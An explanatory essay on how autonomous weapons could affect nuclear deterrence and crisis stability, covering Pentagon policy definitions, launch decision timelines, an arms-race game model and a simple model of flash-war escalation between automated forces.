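# Autonomous weapons and the risk of war between nuclear-armed states

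## Autonomous weapons, nuclear deterrence and the question between them

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Navies and armies have long had simple ones, mostly to shoot down missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a crew to handle, and several governments now want much more capable ones. Most of these governments also have nuclear weapons. They keep the peace with one another partly through nuclear deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of nuclear retaliation. Deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other's forces and about how long it has to decide what to do. Autonomous weapons might disturb those beliefs and so make war between nuclear-armed states more likely, or they might affect only who wins a particular air battle or artillery duel. Judging between these possibilities requires some vocabulary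 from weapons policy and more from nuclear strategy.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Much of the literature starts from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. "Engage" here means attack. The definition depends on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A crude device qualifies if nobody picks its target, while an advanced missile that flies to a target a person picked does not.

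Soldiers and lawyers describe the same distinction in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The directive's term for such a weapon is "semi-autonomous", and the category includes the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that its operator has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve the attack or stop it in time. The line between "on" and "out" can blur, because an operator who has two seconds to object has little practical ability to stop an attack.

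The directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. The last exemption matters for nuclear risk because it includes decision-support systems, which sort information, propose targets or recommend actions to a human commander. A commander who uses such software remains formally in charge but may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's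 output when other evidence should raise doubt.

The 2023 wording, if it still stands, may not last much longer. In June 2026 President Trump gave his defense secretary 90 days to issue an update, which put the deadline in early September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and that its planners now foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

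States have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) opens with the complaint that no one can agree on the meaning even now. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic lists ten countries that invest heavily in the technology and have resisted a binding treaty since 2014. Six of them (the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom) have nuclear weapons.

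Autonomous weapons also differ from remotely controlled and automatic ones. The Reaper drone is remotely controlled because a distant crew steers it and decides when it fires. A ship's defensive system that shoots at incoming missiles is automatic. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe such systems as repeating pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in a fairly orderly environment, against objects rather than people. An autonomous weapon in their sense would be something like an armed drone that searches open country for hours and attacks any vehicles its software classifies as hostile.

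Altmann and Sauer use the term "autonomous weapon" more narrowly than the Pentagon does. A ship's gun that someone has set to fire by itself meets the wording of Directive 3000.09, but Altmann and Sauer treat it as a precursor, so they could write in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. They admit that the boundary is grey, and give the example of a system that automatically fires back at the source of incoming fire. Their narrower definition covers the weapons that are more worrying for nuclear risk, because a gun fixed to a deck may well misfire but cannot travel towards a missile base by itself.

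Autonomy consists largely of software, so a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look the same from the outside. Altmann and Sauer remark that the difference may come down to a box that someone ticks on a screen. A government watching a rival's drones approach cannot tell whether a person set their current course.

### Deterrence and stability

Nuclear deterrence depends less on how many weapons a state has than on how many would survive an attack. Take two rivals, A and B. If A could destroy all of B's nuclear weapons in a first strike, A might be tempted to do so in a severe crisis, and B, knowing this, might be tempted to fire first. If enough of B's weapons would survive to devastate A in return, A has nothing to gain by going first, and B can wait to find out what is happening. Forces that could survive and retaliate in this way are called a second-strike capability. States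 obtain one by putting missiles on submarines, or on heavy trucks that keep moving, so that an enemy can never be sure of finding them all. An attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, whether with nuclear or conventional weapons, is called a counterforce attack.

New weapons can upset this arrangement even if nobody wants them to. The standard Cold War example is the missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 50 missiles. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. The two sides have equal forces in both cases, but in the second, whoever strikes first gains a large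 advantage. These numbers are invented and leave out submarines, which states built partly because silos were vulnerable to a first strike. Altmann and Sauer recall that missiles with several warheads greatly increased fears of a first strike, and that the superpowers later singled them out for reductions.

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats this as the core of the idea but uses a looser definition, in which rivals perceive a balance where nobody needs to start or escalate a war unless one of them has deliberately chosen to. Others widen the term to mean the absence of war between nuclear-armed states. Altmann and Sauer use one of the broadest definitions, counting arms races and the slide from peace into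 conventional war as forms of instability.

The answer can depend on which sense of stability is meant. If a drone clash between India and Pakistan grew into a conventional war, stability in the wide sense would have failed, but stability in the narrow sense would have failed only if the fighting gave one of them a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Evidence that autonomous weapons make border wars more likely is therefore important, but it does not by itself show that they make nuclear war more likely.

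Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Altmann and Sauer take their account of it from the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body of Congress. In 1985 the office classed weapons as destabilising if, in a crisis, they would give a government much stronger reasons to start a nuclear war, especially to start one quickly, before it could find out what was happening and think through its options. The concept included haste long before algorithms became a concern. Relations between two states may be stable in ordinary times but unstable in a crisis, when each starts to consider what it would lose by waiting.

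### Escalation and the postures that invite it

A conflict escalates when it moves from peace to war or, within a war, to a higher level of violence. Strategists sort escalation by intention. It is deliberate when a government means to escalate, as when a state losing a conventional war orders a nuclear strike. It is inadvertent when one side intends an act but does not foresee its effect on the opponent. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft without realising that the enemy also relies on that radar to warn of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from an error or an unauthorised act, such as a false alarm that someone believes.

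The radar is an example of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors, communications or delivery vehicles. Entanglement makes inadvertent escalation more likely because an attacker may damage the enemy's nuclear weapons, or disable the sensors that support them, without meaning to.

Sorting escalation by intention can obscure its causes. A leader who strikes first because he fears that his missiles are about to be destroyed escalates deliberately, even though nobody wanted a nuclear war and the cause may lie in a third party's software. The dangers of autonomy are therefore not limited to accidents. A weapon that works perfectly may do more harm than one that malfunctions if it leads an opponent to believe that his missiles are no longer safe.

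How far a mistake can escalate depends on a state's procedures for using its nuclear weapons. Under launch on warning, a state launches when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Ballistic missiles take about 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so the state must decide in the time left after detection. Launching early keeps its missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but the sensors may be wrong. During the Cold War, according to Altmann and Sauer, warning systems on both sides gave false indications of attack, with causes including sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. People checked these warnings, and neither side launched. A state that waits for the first explosion before responding would not launch on a false alarm, even if nobody checked it.

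Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It protects against decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces, by increasing the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Horowitz regards both launch on warning and pre-delegation as less stable postures, and thinks autonomy in conventional weapons could encourage them. If leaders fear losing a conventional war too quickly to reach a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, they may adopt launch on warning to speed up the decision, or pre-delegate it to someone else. Autonomous weapons could therefore change the conditions under which nuclear weapons are used, even if they have no role in nuclear forces.

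### Tactical advantage and systemic risk

Autonomy offers several tactical advantages, which help one side win an engagement. The operator of a remotely controlled drone has to receive its pictures, think, and send a command back. An autonomous drone avoids this delay, and it has no radio link to an operator for an enemy to jam. When the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he justified it by the pace of war and the spread of cheap precision weapons, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

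Systemic risk is the risk that a local failure spreads through connected parts and endangers the whole. Economists use the term for the risk that one bank's collapse brings down others. Among nuclear-armed states, the connected parts are their forces, warning systems and leaders, and the whole is the peace between them. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat mistakes a foreign frigate for a target and sinks it. The size of that first loss does little to predict whether the failure will spread. If the two governments talk, accept that the sinking was an error and pull back, the failure ends with the loss of the ship and many of its crew. If the frigate's navy retaliates against coastal radars that also watch for nuclear attack, the failure has spread to a nuclear warning system and could endanger the wider peace.

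Tactical advantage concerns who wins an engagement, while systemic risk concerns whether a failure spreads between states. A single property of a weapon may affect both, and speed is the obvious candidate. Altmann and Sauer accept that speed helps on the battlefield, and they fear it for that reason, since a state that gains by it will be slow to give it up. The state that fields the weapon gets the benefit, but everyone bears the risk, including states that had no say. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the resulting pressure in 2016. He said the United States did not intend to delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events moved too fast for humans to react, but it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

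### The debate since 2012

A Pentagon directive set out terms for discussing autonomous weapons in 2012, and the United Nations became a forum for the debate in 2013. Most of the early argument concerned law and ethics: whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, who answers for its errors, and whether letting it kill is an affront to human dignity. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that the consequences for peace and strategic stability had received comparatively little systematic attention. They argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate, and that states should ban them while they still could. Both men belong to a group that campaigns for the control of military robots. They argue by analogy with Cold War experience, the past use of remotely controlled drones and the behaviour of trading algorithms. These analogies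 are reasonable, but they are not direct evidence about autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer also exclude conflicts in which only one side has such weapons from their argument about escalation.

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's original directive on autonomous weapons, and he comments on the revised version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). His best-known concern is accidents in which opposing systems react to each other faster than anyone can step in. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, studied the problem through deterrence theory. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* traced the effect of autonomous weapons on arms races and deterrence to two features, faster operations and reduced human control.

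By 2026 Horowitz had become more cautious about what anyone can claim to know. He finds plausible arguments on both sides. Software might mistake something harmless for a missile launch, or help an enemy track submarines. But it might also detect a real launch sooner, leaving more time to think, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons and to avoid equipment that does not work. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about which effect will prevail. He conjectures that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, the states to watch are those that feel vulnerable, and he mentions North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples.

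Horowitz writes mainly about AI in nuclear systems. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear use. Those statements do not cover conventional drones, and Horowitz acknowledges that conventional uses of AI could strain strategic stability even if every nuclear-armed state were as careful as possible with its nuclear systems.

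## How automation changes the time available for a decision

Automation could give leaders more time to decide about nuclear weapons by speeding up warning, or less time by speeding up conventional war. Comparing these effects requires a rough idea of how the available time is used now.

### From launch to order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out, minute by minute, how the United States would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons during a Russian missile attack. Its figures are estimates, informed by Bruce Blair's experience as a launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) ranks him as the most persistent critic of launch on warning.

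About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust. Warning teams at several headquarters have until the fourth minute to report how confident they are that North America is under attack. If their confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and set up a conference call with whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about the ninth minute. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then spends about a minute on the threat and the possible responses. The president can deliberate from the tenth minute until about the seventeenth. He then tells the Pentagon's war room his choice, and the staff there check his identity with a code and send an order roughly half the length of a tweet. By the twenty-second minute the missile crews have authenticated the order and can begin to fire, and the silos empty over the next five minutes.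 The first Russian warheads explode between the twenty-seventh minute and the thirtieth.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required and the Pentagon commissioned, explains that the United States accepts a warning as a real threat only when two sensors that work on different physical principles agree, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. In Blair's sequence, the ground radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The president may therefore begin to deliberate on the satellites' evidence alone and learn partway through whether the radars agree.

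The president has little room to improvise. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), he can choose from prepared war plans or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for an alternative, and he needs nobody's agreement. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both real events and exercises. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one, an error that a faster communications link would have delivered sooner.

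### What is left for deliberation

The time for deliberation is whatever the other steps leave over:

deliberation time = flight time − (detection and assessment + alert and conference + transmission and execution)

Blair estimates that the first warheads land after 27 minutes. He allots 4 minutes to detection and assessment, 6 to the alert and conference, and 10 to transmission and execution, including 5 for the missiles to leave their silos. This leaves 7 minutes for the decision.

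Suppose, for illustration, that a missile flies for 30 minutes and that the three steps take 5, 5 and 8 minutes. The leader has 12 minutes left to decide. If better software halves the first step, the leader gains 2.5 minutes and has 14.5. If the missile flies for only 12 minutes, the three steps still take 18, which leaves no time to deliberate. Even with the first step halved, they would take 3.5 minutes too long. In this example, a change in flight time affects the time left to decide far more than any plausible change in software.

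Physics also limits how much time software can save. No algorithm can detect a missile before it leaves the ground, and radar can't detect one until it comes into view. In Blair's sequence, the part of the warning step most open to automation runs from the satellite's detection in the first minute to the warning teams' report in the fourth. Even instant assessment would add only three minutes to the president's seven. The extra time might be valuable, but only if the faster assessment is at least as good as the slower one. According to Scientific American, US scientists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. A system that reports in seconds but is wrong more often would give the president more time to decide but less reliable information.

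Other estimates are lower. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, thinks the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Part of the difference may come from when the count begins. If the president waits for radar confirmation and it arrives in the fifteenth minute, Blair's own sequence leaves two minutes before the order must go out.

The formula gives the time before impact, which is a deadline only for a state that has to fire before then. Chambers and colleagues find that in the United States the pressure falls mainly on the silo missiles, which cannot move. Bombers can take off, given enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. In Blair's sequence, the submarines begin to fire 35 minutes or more after the Russian launch, by which time the first warheads have landed. Chambers and colleagues also note that several administrations have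 kept the option of launching on warning while adopting a policy of not relying on it. A president who believes that the submarines will survive can let the deadline pass and find out for certain whether the attack is real. If it is, he would lose the silo missiles but could still retaliate.

A president with plenty of weapons safe from attack might still worry about losing the ability to give the order. Chambers and colleagues accept that he could feel pressed to act at once if he thought his communications were fragile or did not expect to survive. Secure communications may therefore give a leader more time than quick sensors do.

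### Shorter flights

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) puts the flight time of a land-based intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, and that of a missile launched from a submarine closer to American shores at about half that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, puts it at about ten minutes if the submarine fires on a low, flattened path. Blair's sequence, from detection to the last silo launch, takes 20 minutes without any deliberation, so a president could not complete it before such a missile arrived. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection, in which case their flight time would hardly matter.

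Missile flights between India and Pakistan are shorter still. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates that the shortest flight from likely launch sites would take about 300 seconds. It finds that radars and infrared satellites would give roughly equal warning, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine. No time would remain for consultation, so any response before impact would have to be predetermined and automatic. Scientific American reports that a radar of the kind India has imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds of a 300-second flight for every other step.

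In March 2022, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* cites Pakistani military officials who said the flight lasted 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace. The missile therefore crossed the border three minutes after launch, which hardly gave Pakistan's leaders time to meet, let alone learn that the launch was an error.

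Europe faced similar conditions during the Cold War, when nuclear missiles stood close to the front and reaction times were short, according to a commentary in ThePrint. When leaders already have no time to deliberate, faster weapons cannot reduce it further, and better sensors can restore very little. Leaders must either wait for the explosion or decide in advance. Waiting is safer, and India's practice favours it. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), groups India with the states that typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A state that first has to fit a warhead to a missile cannot launch within five minutes, regardless of any computer warning. The danger would grow if a crisis led it to put the two together.

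### How a faster conventional war could press on nuclear decisions

This section has so far considered decisions made after missiles have been launched. Horowitz's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* begins earlier, with the fear of losing a conventional war too quickly. Launch on warning and pre-delegation are responses to different versions of that fear.

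Launch on warning is a response to a missile alarm, so it does not help a government that fears only defeat on the ground. Pre-delegation may help that government, because a commander at the front who already has authority to use a nuclear weapon can do so before enemy forces overrun him. Launch on warning appeals to a government that fears fast conventional strikes will destroy so many of its missiles, or so much of its command system, that it could not retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack and would have to launch before the incoming missiles land.

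Leaders in a conventional war also have much longer to decide than the flight time of a missile. Chambers and colleagues separate decisions that a leader must make within minutes from those that allow hours or a few days. Their main example of the longer kind is a regional war in which the enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. The pressure to respond then comes from the risk of further nuclear strikes, a worsening military situation and wavering allies, and there is no fixed deadline. They did not study autonomous weapons, but such weapons would affect this longer kind of decision. If an army that could once have held out for six days can hold for only one against autonomous forces, its government loses five days in which to negotiate, call for help or accept a limited defeat. The remaining day is much longer than 12 minutes, but it may be too short for a divided cabinet and an ally on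 another continent to agree on a response.

Haste can also make decisions worse. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning, and argues that people under time pressure fall back on intuition. Fast missiles have the same effect, but Horowitz thinks AI differs because it can also take over some of the judgement, which tempts a hurried leader to rely on it (automation bias, discussed later). Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, fears that leaders will act with confidence in situations that call for caution.

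How much this affects nuclear weapons depends on the state. SIPRI considers the risk greatest where forces can launch within minutes, as in Russia and the United States, and smaller where launching takes longer. Johnson agrees with Horowitz that states unsure of their second-strike capability will be more tempted to automate. He adds that an authoritarian government that fears a coup may prefer machines because fewer people are then involved. Pre-delegation, which gives officers advance authority to launch, requires a leader to trust them. A dictator who fears a coup may not trust them, and might therefore respond to the same time pressure with some form of automated launch instead.

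One of several objections to the claim that fast conventional weapons lead to hasty nuclear decisions is that faster drones do not shorten a ballistic missile's flight. The history of early warning supports this objection. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) recounts that the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By that year the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile that could arrive in under 30 minutes and that those radars could not detect. Blair allows 8 to 12 hours for American bombers to reach their targets. The change from bombers to missiles thus cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes because the missiles themselves were faster.

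This answer seems right about missile warning, although some new weapons, such as the advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles that Chambers and colleagues mention, give less warning because sensors detect them late. But it doesn't address the conventional war, because a missile's flight time has no bearing on how soon an army collapses.

Horowitz argues that a rapid conventional defeat need not cause deterrence to fail, because countries already allow for conventional defeat in their nuclear plans. Most scenarios for using nuclear weapons begin with something going wrong on the battlefield, so planners would be somewhat prepared for a rapid defeat. This is a good reason to doubt that autonomous weapons would create a wholly new danger. But a plan for rapid defeat may still be dangerous, because it may consist of pre-delegation. A plan written for a war of weeks also may not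 suit a war of days. Horowitz concedes that the argument weakens where conventional and nuclear forces share a command system, because a purely conventional campaign could then put the nuclear forces at risk.

Defenders of the American system would say that time pressure does not compel anyone to launch. The Council on Foreign Relations reports their view that US forces can withstand a first attack and that no rule requires the president to fire on receipt of a warning. Chambers and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch a massive strike when no threat exists, and note that staff identified every past false alarm before it led to a presidential decision. Chambers and colleagues worry more about a real war, in which a president short of time and information orders a nuclear strike that has effects he did not foresee. A fast conventional war would create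 those conditions and might also destroy some of the sensors on which the president relies, so their reassurance about peacetime alarms does not apply to it.

Horowitz also replies that faster detection gives leaders more time to decide. As the example showed, it gains them minutes at most during a missile's flight. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of an enemy's preparations, so that a government can develop its options and gather advisers before a launch. A few hours of such notice would help more than any improvement in assessing radar data.

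An early alarm about preparations is likely to be less reliable than a late alarm about a launch. SIPRI observes that software may be good at predicting where a missile will land, which follows from physical laws, but much worse at inferring what a government intends. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* mentions that better intelligence could give commanders more time for informed decisions, but could also help them pre-empt an enemy's preparations. A government confident that it could retaliate after an attack would probably use the extra hours to deliberate, while one that expects to lose its missiles might use them to attack first. No state is known to have faced this choice with modern AI, so predicting how a government would use the hours requires judgement about that government.

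### Why both sides may automate

A simple game shows why rivals may not agree to keep warfare slow, even if faster warfare is dangerous for everyone. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to automate part of their conventional forces. A state that automates alone gains an advantage *g* in battle, and its rival loses the same amount. If both automate, the advantages cancel. Each state that automates adds a risk *r* that a crisis will get out of control, and both states bear that risk. It also loses *u* through unreliability, because some of its machines crash, miss or hit its own side.

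This example uses the invented values *g* = 3, *r* = 1 and *u* = 1. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A automates** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

A does better by automating whether B holds back (1 rather than 0) or automates (−3 rather than −4). B faces the same choice, so both automate and each ends up with −3, when each would have had 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither state is reckless or mistaken.

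Whatever B does, automating changes A's payoff by *g* − *r* − *u*, so both states will automate if the battlefield advantage (*g*) exceeds the sum of the shared risk (*r*) and the loss from unreliability (*u*). Each state counts only the risk to itself and ignores the equal risk it imposes on the other.

This reasoning fails if the machines perform badly enough. If *u* rises from 1 to 3, automating leaves either state worse off by 1, whatever the other does, so neither automates. Horowitz similarly argues that competition need not drive states into a race to the bottom on safety, because a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. An army that loses battles because its drones attack the wrong targets would reconsider using them even without a treaty.

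But a state acts on its beliefs about *u*, which may be wrong. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first and then, after some disappointments, to underrate it. In the first period, a state might believe that *u* is 1 when it is 3. If both states make that mistake, both automate and each receives −5, which is worse than anything in the table. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest in this period, when states are enthusiastic enough to deploy the weapons but the algorithms still have serious faults. States can also underrate a new technology. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were ready, which probably hurt their army's performance. Such caution slows the race, but nobody can count on it.

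The reasoning can also fail because *r* is large. Any government can see that an error in the decision to launch nuclear weapons might destroy it, and that saving a minute gains little. Automating a squadron of drones has a clear advantage, and the added risk of nuclear war looks remote. The game therefore suggests that states will automate conventional forces while keeping people in charge of nuclear launch, which roughly matches the declarations by the United States, Britain, France and China. It does not rule out that automating conventional forces will affect the nuclear decision.

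Some governments may fit better a version of the game in which automating first brings little, because the rival soon adapts, but falling behind is disastrous. With *r* and *u* still at 1, suppose the state that automates alone gains only 1 and the one left behind loses 3. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival holds back (0 against −1) and to automate if its rival automates (−3 against −4). Robert Work's 2016 remark about a competitor more willing to delegate sounds like this second case. Proof that the other side is holding back is enough to keep both sides slow in this game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it only makes automating more tempting. Such proof is hard to supply, because the autonomy of a drone lies mostly in software that a rival cannot inspect.

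### Where decisions set the pace and where weapons do

This assumes that *g* is large, which is true only when the human decision takes up a large part of an attack's total time, from the start of the decision to the weapon's arrival. Suppose two drones are close together, and each has a weapon that takes 2 seconds to strike and an operator who takes 10 seconds to approve the shot. Removing the operator cuts the attack from 12 seconds to 2, and the side that does so will usually win. Removing the same 10 seconds from an attack by a missile that flies for 30 minutes cuts the total from 1,810 seconds to 1,800, a difference too small for the victim to notice.

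Where weapons arrive almost at once, the pace of fighting depends on how quickly each side decides, so the pressure to automate is strong. This applies to short-range fights, defence against incoming missiles and shells, electronic jamming, laser weapons and operations in computer networks. The pace of an intercontinental missile exchange, a fleet's ocean crossing or the advance of an army that has to bring up fuel and ammunition depends instead on how fast the weapons and forces can move. In a missile exchange, the defender gains little by reacting faster than the incoming weapons require. If its forces can survive an attack, it does better to wait for a report from another sensor, because a false alarm will usually become apparent in the meantime.

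Autonomous weapons can make each engagement much faster, but the pace of a campaign still depends heavily on trucks and ships, and holding territory takes longer than winning an air battle. This weakens the claim that such weapons could decide a whole war in hours. A state could more plausibly lose its air defences, airfields or command networks that quickly. Losing these might make a government fear for its nuclear forces well before its army had been beaten.

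Conflicts at machine speed and at human speed can also affect each other. A clash between automated programs in a computer network may last a few seconds, but if it disables a system that nuclear commanders also use, they may mistake it for preparation for a first strike. They would then have hours or minutes to interpret an event that ended before they knew about it.

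## How opposing autonomous forces could escalate by reacting to each other

Suppose two rival states have automated their naval patrols, and the patrols meet in waters both states claim. Each side has written rules for when its machines may fire, but neither has seen the other's rules, and nobody has tested the two sets together. Several strategists fear that such forces could start a battle neither government wanted and escalate it before anyone could intervene. They call this a flash war, after the flash crash, a sudden collapse of prices on a stock market.

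### From a false contact to a battle

Altmann and Sauer describe how a flash war might begin. Two large swarms of self-coordinating drones face each other at close range during a severe crisis. A sensor on one drone picks up a glint of sunlight, and the software classifies it as a rocket flame. An abrupt move by the other side or a malfunction could have the same effect. The software has a fraction of a second to respond, since the swarm may not survive if the attack is real. It could make the drones scatter, which would probably do little harm, but if its rules permit a counterattack, some of the drones may fire instead.

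From then on, the original mistake hardly matters, because the second swarm really is under attack and returns fire as designed. The first swarm detects incoming weapons, which fit its earlier misreading, and fires again. Officers on both sides may be watching, but they need a minute or more to work out what is happening. By then each side may have lost dozens of drones and perhaps a nearby crewed ship. Each government also has records in which the other side appears to have fired first.

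Even careful testing might not reveal how opposing autonomous forces could escalate a conflict. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can rehearse these encounters or foresee all their outcomes. A navy can test its drones against a simulated enemy, but the simulation relies on the navy's guesses about the enemy's software, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

Human crews in the same waters can adapt their orders to the situation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make this point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but no AI system of the time could. That is less true now, because language models interpret vague instructions fairly well. But a swarm that must react in a fraction of a second has little time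 to consult one, so its designers would probably still rely on fixed rules.

The exchange may also be hard to stop. States want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, but an officer who has lost the link can't call them back. Horowitz and Scharre note that this could prolong a war after both governments have decided to end it. Similarly, British and American forces fought the Battle of New Orleans after the treaty ending the War of 1812 was signed, because news of the peace travelled slowly.

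In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, a defence researcher at the American non-profit RAND, warns that a government's attempt to calm a conflict by reducing its attacks could backfire. A human opponent may recognise the lull as an offer to talk, but software designed to exploit every tactical opening may respond by attacking harder.

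### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

A simple model gives the condition for escalation. Let *rA* be the amount of force that A sends back for each unit it receives, and let *rB* be the same for B. If A fires one unit, B replies with *rB* units, and A answers that reply with *rA* × *rB* units. Every further round trip multiplies A's fire by the same amount, so after *n* round trips it is

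(*rA* × *rB*)^*n*

times its original size. The exchange grows if *rA* × *rB* is greater than 1, and it dies out if the product is less than 1.

The table assumes that a round trip takes 10 seconds, so that six of them fit into a minute. The values are invented.

| *rA* | *rB* | *rA* × *rB* | A's fire after one minute, as a multiple of its first shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.9 |
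| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

If both sides return slightly more fire than they receive, the fighting grows about ninefold in a minute. It fades if they return slightly less, but it still does damage. For example, if each side returns 90% of the fire it receives, the two sides together eventually fire ten times as much as the original shot.

Separate testing can mislead, as in the case where A's value is 0.9 and B's is 1.2. If A tests its drones against copies of themselves, the product is 0.81 and every simulated clash dies out, so A could reasonably conclude that its rules are safe. Against B's drones, the product is 1.08 and the clash grows. Neither state can calculate that product from its own software alone.

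Altmann and Sauer give an example of this kind of escalation from April 2011, when the pricing algorithms of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out that one seller set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Although the first seller always undercut its rival, each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. No one bought the book, and eventually one of the sellers noticed and intervened.

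Sensor errors can push the product of the two sides' response ratios above 1 even when both sides intend restraint. Suppose each side means to fire 0.9 weapons for every one it receives, but its sensors overcount incoming weapons by a quarter, perhaps because they mistake decoys for weapons. Each side then fires 1.125 weapons for every real one it receives. The product is about 1.27, as it was for the booksellers, and the volume of fire quadruples in a minute.

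Speed determines how far an exchange grows before someone stops it, but not whether it grows. If people had to approve each reply and a round trip took ten minutes, the ninefold increase would take an hour, which is long enough for one government to telephone the other. At machine speed, 30 round trips would happen in the five minutes an officer might need to intervene, and the fire would in theory grow more than 56,000-fold.

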